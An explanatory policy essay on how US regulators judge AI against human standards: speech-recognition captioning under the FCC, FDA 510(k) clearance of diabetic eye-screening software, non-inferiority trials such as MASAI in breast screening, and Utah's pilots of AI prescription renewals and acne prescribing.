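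Captions are difficult to test partly because accuracy and delay interact. People expect a reply within a certain time, so a late caption can be useless even if every word is right. The group's method measures delay up to the moment the first version of a word appears on the screen, even if that version is wrong. The tester decides whether to score the accuracy of the first version or the corrected one. A tester who chose the corrected version would credit a system for both the speed of its wrong guess and the accuracy of its later correction, although the user would have read both versions.

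When an assistant revoices calls, the software always transcribes the same familiar voice, but without an assistant it has to transcribe whoever is on the line. The FCC's 2024 order cites research suggesting that speech recognition may be less accurate for some voices than others, and says that assistants may improve accuracy on a substantial portion of calls. So the quality of the woman's captions could depend on her nurse's accent. The working group wanted test calls to reflect the accents, topics and background noise of real ones, with extra weight on emergency calls, and to include elderly speakers, children under eight and people with deaf accents. This would be a much better test than one using clear recordings, but a single average score could still hide a group of callers for whom the software works badly.

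### Effective communication

The rest of the ADA takes a different approach. State and local governments, and businesses and non-profits that serve the public, must communicate effectively with people who have hearing, vision or speech disabilities by providing "auxiliary aids and services", such as interpreters or written notes. The ADA National Network's factsheet *Effective Communication* describes the goal as communication that is as effective as it is with people without disabilities. The duty also covers companions, such as a deaf father who brings his child to a clinic.

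The standard of comparison is nearly the same as in section 225, but the test applies to each person individually. Under the Justice Department's regulations, the right aid depends on how the person communicates, how long and complex the communication is, and the setting. Someone may need only a written note to buy shoes but an interpreter to discuss surgery. Public bodies must also give primary consideration to the aid the disabled person requests.

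The FCC instead certifies a provider for all its customers and calls, typically for five years, because it can't hold a hearing on each of several hundred million minutes of calls. But certification doesn't show whether a particular patient understood a particular nurse. Suppose the patient has told the clinic that her captions garble that nurse's accent. The clinic might still have to send her the dose in writing, even if her caption provider meets every FCC standard.

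The working group found the same variation among caption users. Someone with severe hearing loss may need more accurate captions than someone who can hear most of the words, and people may accept caption errors in a chat with a friend that they would not accept in a call with a doctor.

### The option of a human

One way to account for individual needs is to let users choose during the call. In May 2024 TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, filed a petition with the FCC for TDIforAccess, the National Association of the Deaf and the Hearing Loss Association of America. According to *FCC Seeks Comment on a Petition to Require a Communications Assistant Option* (2024), a notice from the fund's administrator, Rolka Loube, the petition asked the FCC to require any provider that relies on speech recognition to let users switch to a human communications assistant at any point.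 The groups also wanted quality standards and no new certifications until the FCC had dealt with the petition. Providers disagreed about the proposal, and some welcomed it, according to Communications Daily's *IP CTS Providers Disagree on Need for Communications Assistant Mandate Request* (2024).

Since 2018, the FCC has held that customers who want human assistants can choose a provider that has them. This is reasonable for someone who always wants an assistant. It is less help to someone who is happy with automatic captions until a doctor with an unfamiliar accent starts reading out test results, because she can't change provider in the middle of a call. Requiring every provider to let users switch to an assistant during a call would force the software-only companies to hire or contract for assistants who might sit idle for much of the day, and the fund would probably end up paying for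 them. The switch would also protect users only from errors they notice, so it wouldn't help someone who reads "fifty milligrams" and doesn't realize the caption is wrong.

Text relay reached the same point later, when the FCC certified two companies, InnoCaption and Nagish, in late 2024 to run it with no person involved. Text relay users have more to lose from errors, since most rely on the text alone, while most caption users can also hear something. In its January 2026 notice the FCC asked whether the accuracy standard for text relay should therefore be stricter. It also asked whether it should act to keep human-assisted text relay from disappearing, perhaps by requiring a human option in every text relay service, or whether the existing choice of providers was enough. T-Mobile was then the only company offering the human version. The notice mentions the 2024 petition on captioned calls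 in a footnote but does not rule on it.

The comment period on the notice closed on 16 April 2026 and the reply period on 18 May, according to the Federal Register (2026). Two later orders leave the question open. The June order on rates extended the text relay payment formula to June 2027, at $2.27 a minute, while the FCC works on a replacement. The FCC's *Report and Order* (2026), from August, only removes a requirement to support an obsolete format for text telephones.

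The $2.27 rate applies to both human and automatic text relay. InnoCaption suggested that the FCC consider separate rates, but the June order left that for another proceeding. In captioning, the FCC had concluded that a single rate gave providers a substantial incentive to limit the use of human assistants even when customers preferred them. If a single rate has the same effect in text relay, T-Mobile may drop its assistants before the FCC has decided whether any users need them.

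## Medical devices: substantial equivalence to an earlier device

Congress told the FCC to measure relay services against a hearing person's call, a demanding standard that nobody has yet quantified. For medical devices, Congress chose a standard that is easier to check, equivalence to an earlier device. A company can sell most new devices in the United States by showing that each is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate, instead of proving from scratch that it is safe and works.

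The system dates from 1976, when Congress divided devices into three classes by how much regulation they need. A new device starts in Class III, the strictest, and usually needs premarket approval, for which the company must show safety and effectiveness without relying on comparison to an earlier device. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts that the device is substantially equivalent to an earlier one, called the predicate, the new device goes into the predicate's class instead. The application is called a 510(k), after a section of the statute, and the FDA's acceptance is called clearance.

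Shapiro, who defends the system in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, says that 98% of reviewed devices take this route. Most AI devices do too. Of the 168 that the FDA authorised in 2024, it cleared 159 through a 510(k), according to Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

### The test, applied to an eye scan

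EyeArt, from the Californian company Eyenuk, checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness. A clinic assistant takes the photographs, and the software reports whether it has found more than mild disease, without a doctor having to read the images. The FDA cleared EyeArt in August 2020. According to the clearance papers, as transcribed by the medical software firm Innolitics, its predicate (the earlier device it was compared with) was IDx-DR, a similar eye test that the FDA had allowed onto the market in 2018.

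FDA's guidance for companies and its own reviewers, *The 510(k) Program* (2014), sets out the order of the decisions. The reviewer starts with the predicate, which must have been legally marketed. A device the FDA has taken off the market doesn't qualify, but one its maker withdrew voluntarily still can. The company also can't rely on one device for its purpose and another for its technology.

The reviewer then asks whether the two devices have the same intended use, meaning the same general purpose. This is broader than the "indications for use", which name the disease and the patients. The indications can differ if a comparison with the predicate can settle any safety issues the difference raises. IDx-DR was for adults with diabetes who had never been diagnosed with retinopathy. EyeArt was for adults who had never been diagnosed with more than mild retinopathy, so it could also test people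 already diagnosed with mild retinopathy. EyeArt also gave an extra result for disease that threatens sight. The FDA accepted that the two devices had the same intended use.

The third question is whether the technology is the same. If it is, the FDA clears the device without going further. Both eye tests were AI software that analysed two photographs of each eye, but they used different algorithms and cameras. The review therefore continued to the fourth question, which is whether the differences raise "different questions of safety and effectiveness". If they do, the 510(k) fails. If they don't, the reviewer asks whether the company's test methods are sound and whether its data show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

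### What counts as a different question

The FDA defines a different question as one that the new technology raises, that did not apply to the predicate, and that is a significant concern. One of its examples is a tool for dissecting embryos. If the predicate cuts mechanically and the new device uses a laser, the reviewer has to ask how the heat affects the embryo, a question that did not apply to the predicate. The new device therefore fails at this step, however good its data are.

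A knee implant with a new coating can pass the FDA's test for substantial equivalence. The FDA reasons that the new coating raises the same questions as the old one, namely whether it is compatible with the body and whether it affects how the implant is fixed in place.

Whether a new device raises a different question from the earlier one depends on how broadly the reviewer words the question. "Is the coating compatible with the body?" applies to every coating, while "does this compound break down after ten years?" might apply to only one. Eyenuk wrote that its algorithms differed from those in IDx-DR but raised no new issues. That is true if the question is whether the software finds disease accurately in photographs, but no change of algorithm could raise a different question under that wording. The guidance gives examples but no rule for choosing the wording, and the FDA acknowledges that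 it rarely rejects a device at this step.

The criterion should matter more when software takes over a decision. Suppose the predicate marks suspicious spots on a scan for a doctor to look at, and the new device sends the patient home without a doctor seeing the scan. Even if the two algorithms are identical, the second device raises a new question about what happens when no doctor is there to catch a mistake.

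For the last step, the FDA asked for clinical data in fewer than 10% of submissions to its main device office, as of 2014. Eyenuk, however, reported results for 655 people at 11 sites, using expert readers' grades as the correct answers. In the largest group, 335 people at primary care clinics, the software flagged 92 of the 99 diseased eyes it could assess, a sensitivity of 92.9%. It correctly passed 457 of 534 healthy eyes, a specificity of 85.6%. Eyenuk had such a large trial because it had planned for a different, harder route. When the trial began, IDx-DR was not yet on the market and there was no predicate.

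### The De Novo route

A device with no predicate starts in Class III, however modest its risks, but Congress created the De Novo request as a way to reclassify it. The company asks the FDA to judge the device on its own evidence and, if the risks are low to moderate, to create a new device type for it. IDx took this route with IDx-DR. According to Jones Day's *FDA Permits Marketing of First Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Device* (2018), the FDA also gave IDx-DR a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review.

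*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the IDx-funded trial, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites in 2017. After four hours of training, clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures and submitted them to the software. Certified photographers took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes, and expert readers in Wisconsin graded those without seeing the software's answers. An outside company kept the software locked so that IDx could not change it during the trial.

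The researchers set targets in advance, with advice from the FDA, of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Of the 819 people they could analyse, 198 had more than mild disease, and the software flagged 173 of them. It correctly gave a negative result for 556 of the other 621. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, both above target.

The formal test was easier to pass than the targets suggest, because the trial only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so true sensitivity could be below the 85% target. The lower bound for specificity was 88.3%, well above its target.

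At these rates, in a clinic where one patient in ten has the disease, the software would catch 87 cases out of every 1,000 patients, miss 13, and send about 84 people to a specialist unnecessarily. Patients with a negative result are told to come back in a year. Most of the 13 can safely wait that long, since the software flagged 37 of the 38 people in the trial whose disease threatened their sight.

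The software's function is also narrower than an eye doctor's. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the software gave six of them a negative result. The numbers are small and the trial was not designed to test for this, but an eye doctor would also look for glaucoma. The trial had no group of doctors taking the same test. The next section covers trials that did.

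In 2018 the FDA created a new Class II type, the "retinal diagnostic software device", according to Innolitics' *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR*. The FDA attached special controls, requirements that every later device of the type must meet. A company has to provide clinical data on sensitivity and specificity, but the controls don't set a minimum sensitivity. It also has to train the people who take the photographs and warn users that the software doesn't look for other diseases.

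From then on, other companies could use IDx-DR as a predicate, as Eyenuk did for EyeArt. The two products may not make the same mistakes. Based on the trial figures, EyeArt would miss about 7 in 100 diseased cases, and IDx-DR about 13. EyeArt would wrongly flag about 14 in 100 healthy cases, and IDx-DR about 9. The comparison is rough, because Eyenuk counted eyes, IDx counted patients, and the two trials recruited different people. EyeArt's clearance rested on these separate trials, so Eyenuk did not have to compare the two tests on the same patients.

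### Equivalence is not safety

Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery when her pacemaker failed in 1990. She sued the manufacturer, Medtronic, under state law, and Medtronic argued that federal device law preempted her claims. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let the case go ahead, partly because the 510(k) process is "focused on equivalence, not safety". The FDA had cleared the pacemaker's wire as equivalent to devices from before 1976, and nobody had ever reviewed those for safety.

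The FDA replies that safety underlies every decision about equivalence. Since 1990 the statute has required a device with different technology to be "as safe and effective" as a legally marketed one. This requirement is real, but it is a comparison, so it can only be as reassuring as the evidence for the predicate. It is much more reassuring for EyeArt, whose predicate had been through a trial, than it was for Lohr's pacemaker.

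Clearance is also different from approval. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), it "does not in any way denote official approval", and a company that creates an impression of approval misbrands its device. People often confuse the two. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), for example, counts 1,524 entries in the FDA's catalogue, most of which the agency has probably cleared rather than approved.

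Clearance also doesn't show that two products on sale today agree with each other. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a 2026 review of AI that measures plaque in heart arteries, makes this point about products from different companies. A patient's plaque may seem to have grown between two scans only because the second hospital used different software. The review adds that clearance doesn't certify any clinical benefit.

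### Chains of predicates

A cleared device can serve as the predicate for the next one, so comparisons form chains. For example, FDA (2023) cleared an updated version of EyeArt, using the 2020 version as its predicate.

| | IDx-DR, 2018 | EyeArt, 2020 | EyeArt, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate | None | IDx-DR | EyeArt, 2020 |
| Adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of | Any retinopathy | More than mild retinopathy | Any retinopathy |
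| Cameras | One Topcon model | Two Canon models | All three |
| Result | For the patient | For each eye, plus a result for sight-threatening disease | For each eye, plus a result for sight-threatening disease |

Each change is small and Eyenuk had data for it, but small changes can add up. Suppose each new version of a test catches two fewer cases in every 100 than the version before. A trial the size of Eyenuk's, which had a confidence interval of about ten points for sensitivity, would have little chance of detecting that drop. After five new versions, sensitivity would have fallen from 90% to 80%, and no reviewer would have had to compare the last version with the first.

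This probably hasn't happened with eye tests. Companies measure them against a fixed reference, the judgments of expert graders, so a fall to 80% would show up in the published figures. In the 2023 trial the new EyeArt had a sensitivity of about 95%. Newer competitors also run trials. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three for AEYE-DS. But there is pressure to simplify the tests. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a successor to IDx-DR that works with a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one picture of each eye instead of two and covers less of the retina.

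Most AI devices have weaker protection against drift. Almarie and colleagues traced the predicates of the devices that the FDA cleared in 2024 and found 141 different ones. The FDA had cleared 137 of these through 510(k)s, based on their equivalence to still earlier devices, and the other 4 through De Novo. Only 49 of the 168 public summaries gave both sensitivity and specificity. Some devices, such as software that sharpens images, don't diagnose anything and have no such figures, but for many of the others an outsider couldn't detect drift by comparing summaries.

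Some chains pass from ordinary software to AI. Fifty of the 141 predicates were not AI devices. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023), an earlier study of clearances from 2019 to 2021, likewise found that more than a third of AI devices originated from non-AI ones. AI devices raise the question of how they will behave on patients unlike those in their training data, which doesn't arise for programs with hand-written rules because they have no training data. This looks like a different question of safety and effectiveness, but the FDA evidently didn't treat it as one for these devices.

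A predicate can also be for a different condition, body part or type of image than the new device. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, a 2026 study of intensive care products, found three products with such predicates. This is possible because intended use is defined broadly. If the function is "analyse an image and alert a doctor", software that reads brain scans can be the predicate for software that reads chest X-rays.

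The metal-on-metal hip implant is the usual cautionary example from outside AI. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, cites it as a case where failing to appreciate the differences between versions had disastrous effects on patients.

### Updates after clearance

A company that changes a cleared device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness needs a new 510(k). This is awkward for AI software, which a company can retrain every few months. In 2019 the FDA published a draft framework for such changes, and in late 2022 Congress gave the agency the power to authorise predetermined change control plans.

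In such a plan, the company lists the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without a new application. Eyenuk's 2023 update, for example, added a camera. Under a plan, Eyenuk might have agreed to test any new camera on a set number of patients and to release the update only if sensitivity stayed above a set figure. The FDA record for the 2020 EyeArt shows no authorised plan, so Eyenuk filed again.

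An update is then compared with the device's own earlier version, which raises the same worry about drift. Congress addressed part of this problem by allowing only the version the FDA originally cleared, not one the company has since changed under a plan, to serve as a predicate for other devices. But the company still runs the tests itself, and the FDA doesn't check the results before patients get the new version. In 2024 only 28 of the 168 authorised devices had a plan, according to Almarie and colleagues.

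### Generative AI and decision support

Generative AI, which writes text or produces images instead of choosing from a fixed list of results, fits the test badly. EyeArt can report only that it found disease, that it didn't, or that it can't grade the picture, so a trial can count how often each answer is right. A therapy chatbot has no fixed set of replies to test in this way. The FDA has already let apps that take patients through fixed lessons in cognitive behavioural therapy onto the market, and a chatbot company could name one as its predicate and claim the same intended use. But people wrote every sentence in the app, while a chatbot could give a suicidal patient a harmful reply that nobody wrote. That clearly seems to raise a different question of safety, so the De Novo route would suit the chatbot better.

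The FDA consulted its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about generative AI devices in November 2024 and about mental health products that use generative AI in November 2025. At the time of the second meeting, the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health.

Some decision-support software does not have to show substantial equivalence, because US law has excluded it from the definition of a device since 2016. To be excluded, the software must advise a health professional, allow that professional to review the basis for its advice independently, and not analyse medical images. EyeArt would not qualify because it analyses medical images.

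In 2022 the FDA said that software giving one specific recommendation, instead of a list of options, was generally a device. In January 2026 it announced that it would not enforce device rules against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. An AI assistant that reads a patient's notes and recommends one drug could therefore reach doctors without anyone comparing it with an earlier product. The policy relies on doctors to check the advice, which is reasonable if they review the basis for it, but less so if they come to accept it because it is usually right.

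### Speed and experience

The best argument for substantial equivalence is that delay also harms patients. Fewer than half of people with diabetes get the eye examinations that doctors recommend, according to Abràmoff and colleagues, so if a good test arrives a year late, some people will lose sight they could have kept. In 2024, AI devices took a median of 151 days to get through 510(k) and 372 days through De Novo.

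Making every company prove again what the FDA already knows would also be wasteful. In its 1986 memo on the test, *Premarket Notification Review Program*, the agency warned that judging equivalence too narrowly would burden industry unnecessarily and shut new manufacturers out of markets that older ones already occupied. It also warned that judging too broadly would let devices with new risks through without adequate control.

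Experience with a type of device can justify lighter review. When the FDA proposed moving some image-analysis software to the 510(k) route, it cited only three recalls, none in the most serious category, and one report of a problem, according to RAPS. This is decent evidence, but it is weaker for diagnostic software than for a hip implant. A patient with a broken implant knows that something is wrong, but a patient whom the software wrongly tells to come back in a year may lose some sight and never connect the loss with the software, so nobody files a report.

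AI predicates also tend to be new. Among the devices that the FDA cleared in 2024, the median AI predicate had been on the market for 1.9 years, which is too short to learn much about diseases that develop slowly. The case for relying on experience is strongest when companies have to collect it. The controls on eye tests partly require this, since every new product needs clinical data. The FDA could go further by setting a minimum sensitivity, so that a new test would have to meet a fixed standard as well as match the last one.

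## Comparing AI with a professional: clinical trials and licences

The IDx-DR trial compared the software with fixed targets, not with doctors. People who want to give a doctor's task to AI usually make a stronger claim, that the AI does the task as well as doctors. To test that, researchers need results from both the AI and doctors, and a rule for how large a gap is acceptable.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

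Suppose clinicians read 100 cases and get 12 wrong, while an AI system reads another 100 and gets 22 wrong. The usual statistical test gives a p-value of about 0.06, which means that if the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time. Researchers normally call a difference significant only if that figure is below 5%, so they could truthfully report "no significant difference", and a careless reader would conclude that the AI is as good as the clinicians.

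The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, is more informative. Here it runs from about 20 points worse than the clinicians to 0.3 points better, so the AI could be as good as the clinicians or much worse. Smaller tests have wider intervals, so a company that wanted to find no significant difference could test its product on only 20 patients.

A non-inferiority test starts by assuming that the AI is unacceptably worse than the professional, and researchers need evidence to reject that assumption. Before collecting data, they choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall in the AI's performance they will accept. The AI passes only if the whole confidence interval for its shortfall is below that margin. A small trial has a wide interval and will usually fail, so testing too few patients doesn't make it easier to pass.

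### A worked example

Suppose clinicians are right in 880 of 1,000 cases, or 88%, and the AI is right in 860 of another 1,000, or 86%. The AI is 2 points worse. The uncertainty in that figure comes from the standard error:

standard error = √(0.88 × 0.12 / 1,000 + 0.86 × 0.14 / 1,000) ≈ 0.01503

95% interval = −0.02 ± 1.96 × 0.01503, or about −4.95 to +0.95 percentage points

The AI passes with a 5-point margin, because the largest shortfall in the interval is 4.95 points, but it fails with a 3-point margin. Failing means that the trial couldn't rule out a shortfall of more than 3 points, not that the AI is proven to be that much worse. The interval also includes zero, so another team could describe the same data as showing no significant difference.

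If the percentages stay the same but each group has 10,000 cases, the interval shrinks to between −2.93 and −1.07, so the AI passes even with the 3-point margin. But the whole interval is below zero, so the AI is almost certainly worse than the clinicians. "Non-inferior" means only that the AI isn't worse by more than the margin.

Choosing the margin is therefore a medical judgement. A 5-point margin allows up to 50 extra mistakes per 1,000 patients, which may be fine if a mistake means an unnecessary second appointment but not if it means a missed cancer. A shortfall is only worth accepting if patients get something in return, such as a faster answer, or any answer at all where there is no clinician. Researchers also have to set the margin in advance, since anyone who had already seen the interval in this example would be tempted to choose 5 points.

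### How repeated passes lower the standard

Once an AI system has passed a test, it may become the comparator for the next system. Every test in the table below has 1,000 cases in each group and a 5-point margin.

| System | Correct | Compared with | Worst end of the interval | Worst end against the original clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | 86% | Clinicians, 88% | −4.95 | −4.95 |
| Second AI | 84.5% | First AI | −4.61 | −6.51 |
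| Third AI | 83% | Second AI | −4.73 | −8.08 |
| Fourth AI | 81.5% | Third AI | −4.85 | −9.64 |

All four systems pass, but the fourth makes 185 mistakes per 1,000 cases, compared with the clinicians' 120, and would have failed a direct comparison with them. Statisticians call this "biocreep". It resembles the drift that chains of predicates allow in device clearance.

The obvious remedy is to compare every new system with the original clinicians, or at least with their recorded results, but this gets harder over time. If a hospital has used AI for ten years, its clinicians may be out of practice without it, and a new system could outperform them while being no better than the old one.

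### The MASAI trial

Swedish researchers ran MASAI, a non-inferiority trial of AI in breast screening. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram, and Lund University says radiologists are in short supply. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI and excluded 19 from the analysis. That left 53,043 in the AI group and 52,872 in the other, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

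The radiologists with AI found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0, and their reading workload fell by 44%, according to the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. But a screening programme can also find more cancers by detecting ones that would never have caused harm. The main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Radiologists missed some of these, and others grew quickly after the scan.

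The researchers set a margin of 20%, which meant that the confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's interval cancer rate to the other group's had to stay below 1.20. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 cancers against 93. The ratio was 0.88, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported screening passed narrowly and would have failed with a 15% margin. The 20% margin allowed about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women.

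The trial's best estimate is that AI reduces interval cancers, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.41). The evidence is stronger that AI improves sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without (p = 0.031). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so screening with AI caught more cancers without causing more false alarms.

An earlier analysis of MASAI shows why confidence intervals are more useful than p-values. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, with a p-value of 0.052. The difference was not statistically significant, as in the example with 100 cases, but the interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from 1.0 to 1.5, which gave good reason to think that detection had not fallen. In the 100-case example, the interval extended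 to 20 points worse.

MASAI compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it. At least one radiologist read each mammogram in both groups, so the trial did not test AI alone, but it is evidence that software can replace the second reader for most mammograms.

The MASAI trial also tested only one version of one product, Transpara 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared it with version 2.1. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers, the figures were similar, at 44.5% and 45.0%. The newer version looks at least as good on these figures, but the score determines whether a second radiologist sees the scan, so an update changes how the screening process works.

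### Why stored cases can mislead

Most of the evidence on AI reading mammograms without a radiologist comes from stored scans. In a reader study, radiologists and software both read old mammograms for which researchers already know whether the patient had cancer. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen cancer case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

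According to *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, AI scored 0.87 and radiologists 0.81 in reader studies of mammograms. The two performed about equally well when researchers compared AI with the decisions radiologists had made on consecutive women in real screening programmes.

Radiologists probably do worse in reader studies because the job is different. In MASAI fewer than 1 woman in 100 had cancer, but researchers usually include a much higher share of cancers in a reader study so that they can measure sensitivity without thousands of scans. Radiologists who expect cancers will flag more healthy scans. In one reader study that *ESR Essentials* describes, radiologists working without AI had a specificity of 77%, which in a screening programme would mean recalling about 230 of every 1,000 healthy women. The MASAI radiologists gave false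 alarms to about 15 per 1,000. Some of the gap is probably because researchers choose harder cases, but a clinic would not accept a radiologist who raised that many false alarms. Readers in these studies may also lack the patient's earlier scans or a colleague to ask, and their mistakes don't harm patients.

Comparing AI with past decisions has the opposite bias. The records include a cancer only if somebody eventually found it. If the software flags a cancer that both radiologists missed and nobody found during follow-up, the researchers will count it as a false alarm.

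*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2025, reports an average AUC of about 0.89 for AI working alone. The expected range in a new screening programme is 0.73 to 0.96, from mediocre to excellent. The review concludes that the evidence needed to replace the radiologist does not yet exist.

### What a licence adds

Even if somebody produced that evidence, a hospital would still have to ask whether the software may sign the report, because the law generally reserves such decisions for licensed professionals.

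A doctor who renews a woman's prescription for apixaban, a blood thinner, owes her a duty of care, which includes checking for bleeding and for kidney problems that affect the dose. If her case is too complicated, the doctor must refer her to someone else. If the doctor is careless, a licensing board can restrict or remove the licence, and malpractice insurance can pay for the harm. A trial could show that software makes the right decision as often as doctors do, but that would not determine who has these duties when the software renews the prescription.

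### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing this in practice. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can relax state rules for a named company for a limited time if the agency that enforces them consents. The first medical agreement was with Doctronic, whose chatbot answers health questions. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. The service opened in January 2026.

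A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The software checks a national prescription database, asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests, and then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a drug or change a dose. The approved list has well over a hundred drugs, including apixaban, but no controlled substances.

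Under the original plan, a physician would approve each renewal for the first 250 patients before it went to the pharmacy, and review each renewal for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. Physicians would then check a monthly sample of 5% to 10%. The state later tightened the first stage to cover 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

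In April 2026, 11 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot. They objected that they had heard about it only after it was running. They also argued that a doctor must reassess the patient at every refill, because the dose may need changing or a new drug may interact with the old one. Without that check, patients may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

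The state refused, replying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal and that the safeguards were designed "to replicate the standard of care". It also reminded the board that its role is advisory.

The two sides compared the software with different standards. The board described what a doctor ought to do at each refill, while Doctronic noted in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical contact with the patient. Both are probably right. Software that asks eight sets of questions may be more careful than a busy doctor who clicks "approve" and still fall short of what the doctor's licence requires.

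The same problem came up over medical records. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether the AI should need access to a patient's existing record, and weighed the benefits against the information that doctors across the country usually have when they renew a prescription. This comparison is a fair way to test whether patients end up worse off than now, but it sets a low standard if ordinary practice is careless. A state that is writing new rules anyway could ask for more. Utah has since strengthened the pilot's requirements on records and continuity of care, according to the state's slides.

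### Acne prescriptions

On 5 October 2026 a second company, Nolla Health, began using AI to start treatment as well as continue it. Adults with mild or moderate acne pay $4.99 a month, fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. The system produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription in 10 to 15 minutes (Leib, 2026, *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*). It can prescribe only creams and other treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin. It must block or escalate cases where the acne is severe or the patient is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding.

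Two physicians independently approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For up to 500 more, the system prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, physicians check a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

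This is a wider function than renewal, since the system has to decide what is wrong with the patient. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, said the system would free dermatologists to deal with melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. This is a good argument if dermatologists then see more patients with suspicious moles. However, a dermatologist who looks at a patient's acne may also notice a mole the patient never mentioned, and a target for agreement on acne prescriptions doesn't measure that.

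### What 95% agreement shows

The Utah pilots don't meet the standard of the MASAI trial. They have no control group or non-inferiority margin, and they mostly measure whether physicians agree with the AI rather than whether patients do as well as they would have without it.

The first stages are also small. If physicians agree with 96 of Nolla's first 100 prescriptions, the true rate could be from about 90% to 99%, so a system that falls short of the 95% target could easily pass. If none of the first 600 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 200. The rate is surely much lower for acne creams, but a similar result for blood thinners would not be very reassuring.

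A physician who sees the AI's recommendation on the screen may also accept it without much thought, and the physicians who reviewed Doctronic's AI work for the company. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that they broadly agreed with the AI in the first five months of data, but that the sample was small. Utah has since begun an independent evaluation.

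Agreement rates also need a human baseline, because doctors disagree with each other. According to the state's slides, reviewers agreed with Doctronic's AI about as often as they agreed among themselves. This comparison is more informative than a fixed 95% threshold, since no system can be expected to agree with two doctors who disagree. The state also asks how serious each disagreement was. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, after about three months no disagreement was rated worse than "minor-to-moderate risk" and nobody had reported a serious safety incident. An outside team that deliberately attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

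A proper trial of renewals would be feasible. Researchers could randomly assign patients to the AI or to their usual doctor's office, then count how many receive a drug or dose they should not have had and how many run out of medicine. Suppose that 1 in 100 usual renewals is harmful, and that the researchers will tolerate at most half a percentage point more. They would then need about 6,200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of passing a system that is as safe as usual care. That is far more than 250, but the trial would still be much smaller than MASAI.

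### Who answers for mistakes

Utah says it does not license AI companies to practise medicine. It divides the parts of a licence between the company, a physician and the state.

| Part of a licence | An ordinary doctor | The Utah pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Years of training and exams | Agreement with physicians on one task |
| Duty of care | The doctor who treats the patient | A named physician, and the company |
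| Discipline | The state can act against the licence | The state can end the agreement at any time, for any reason |
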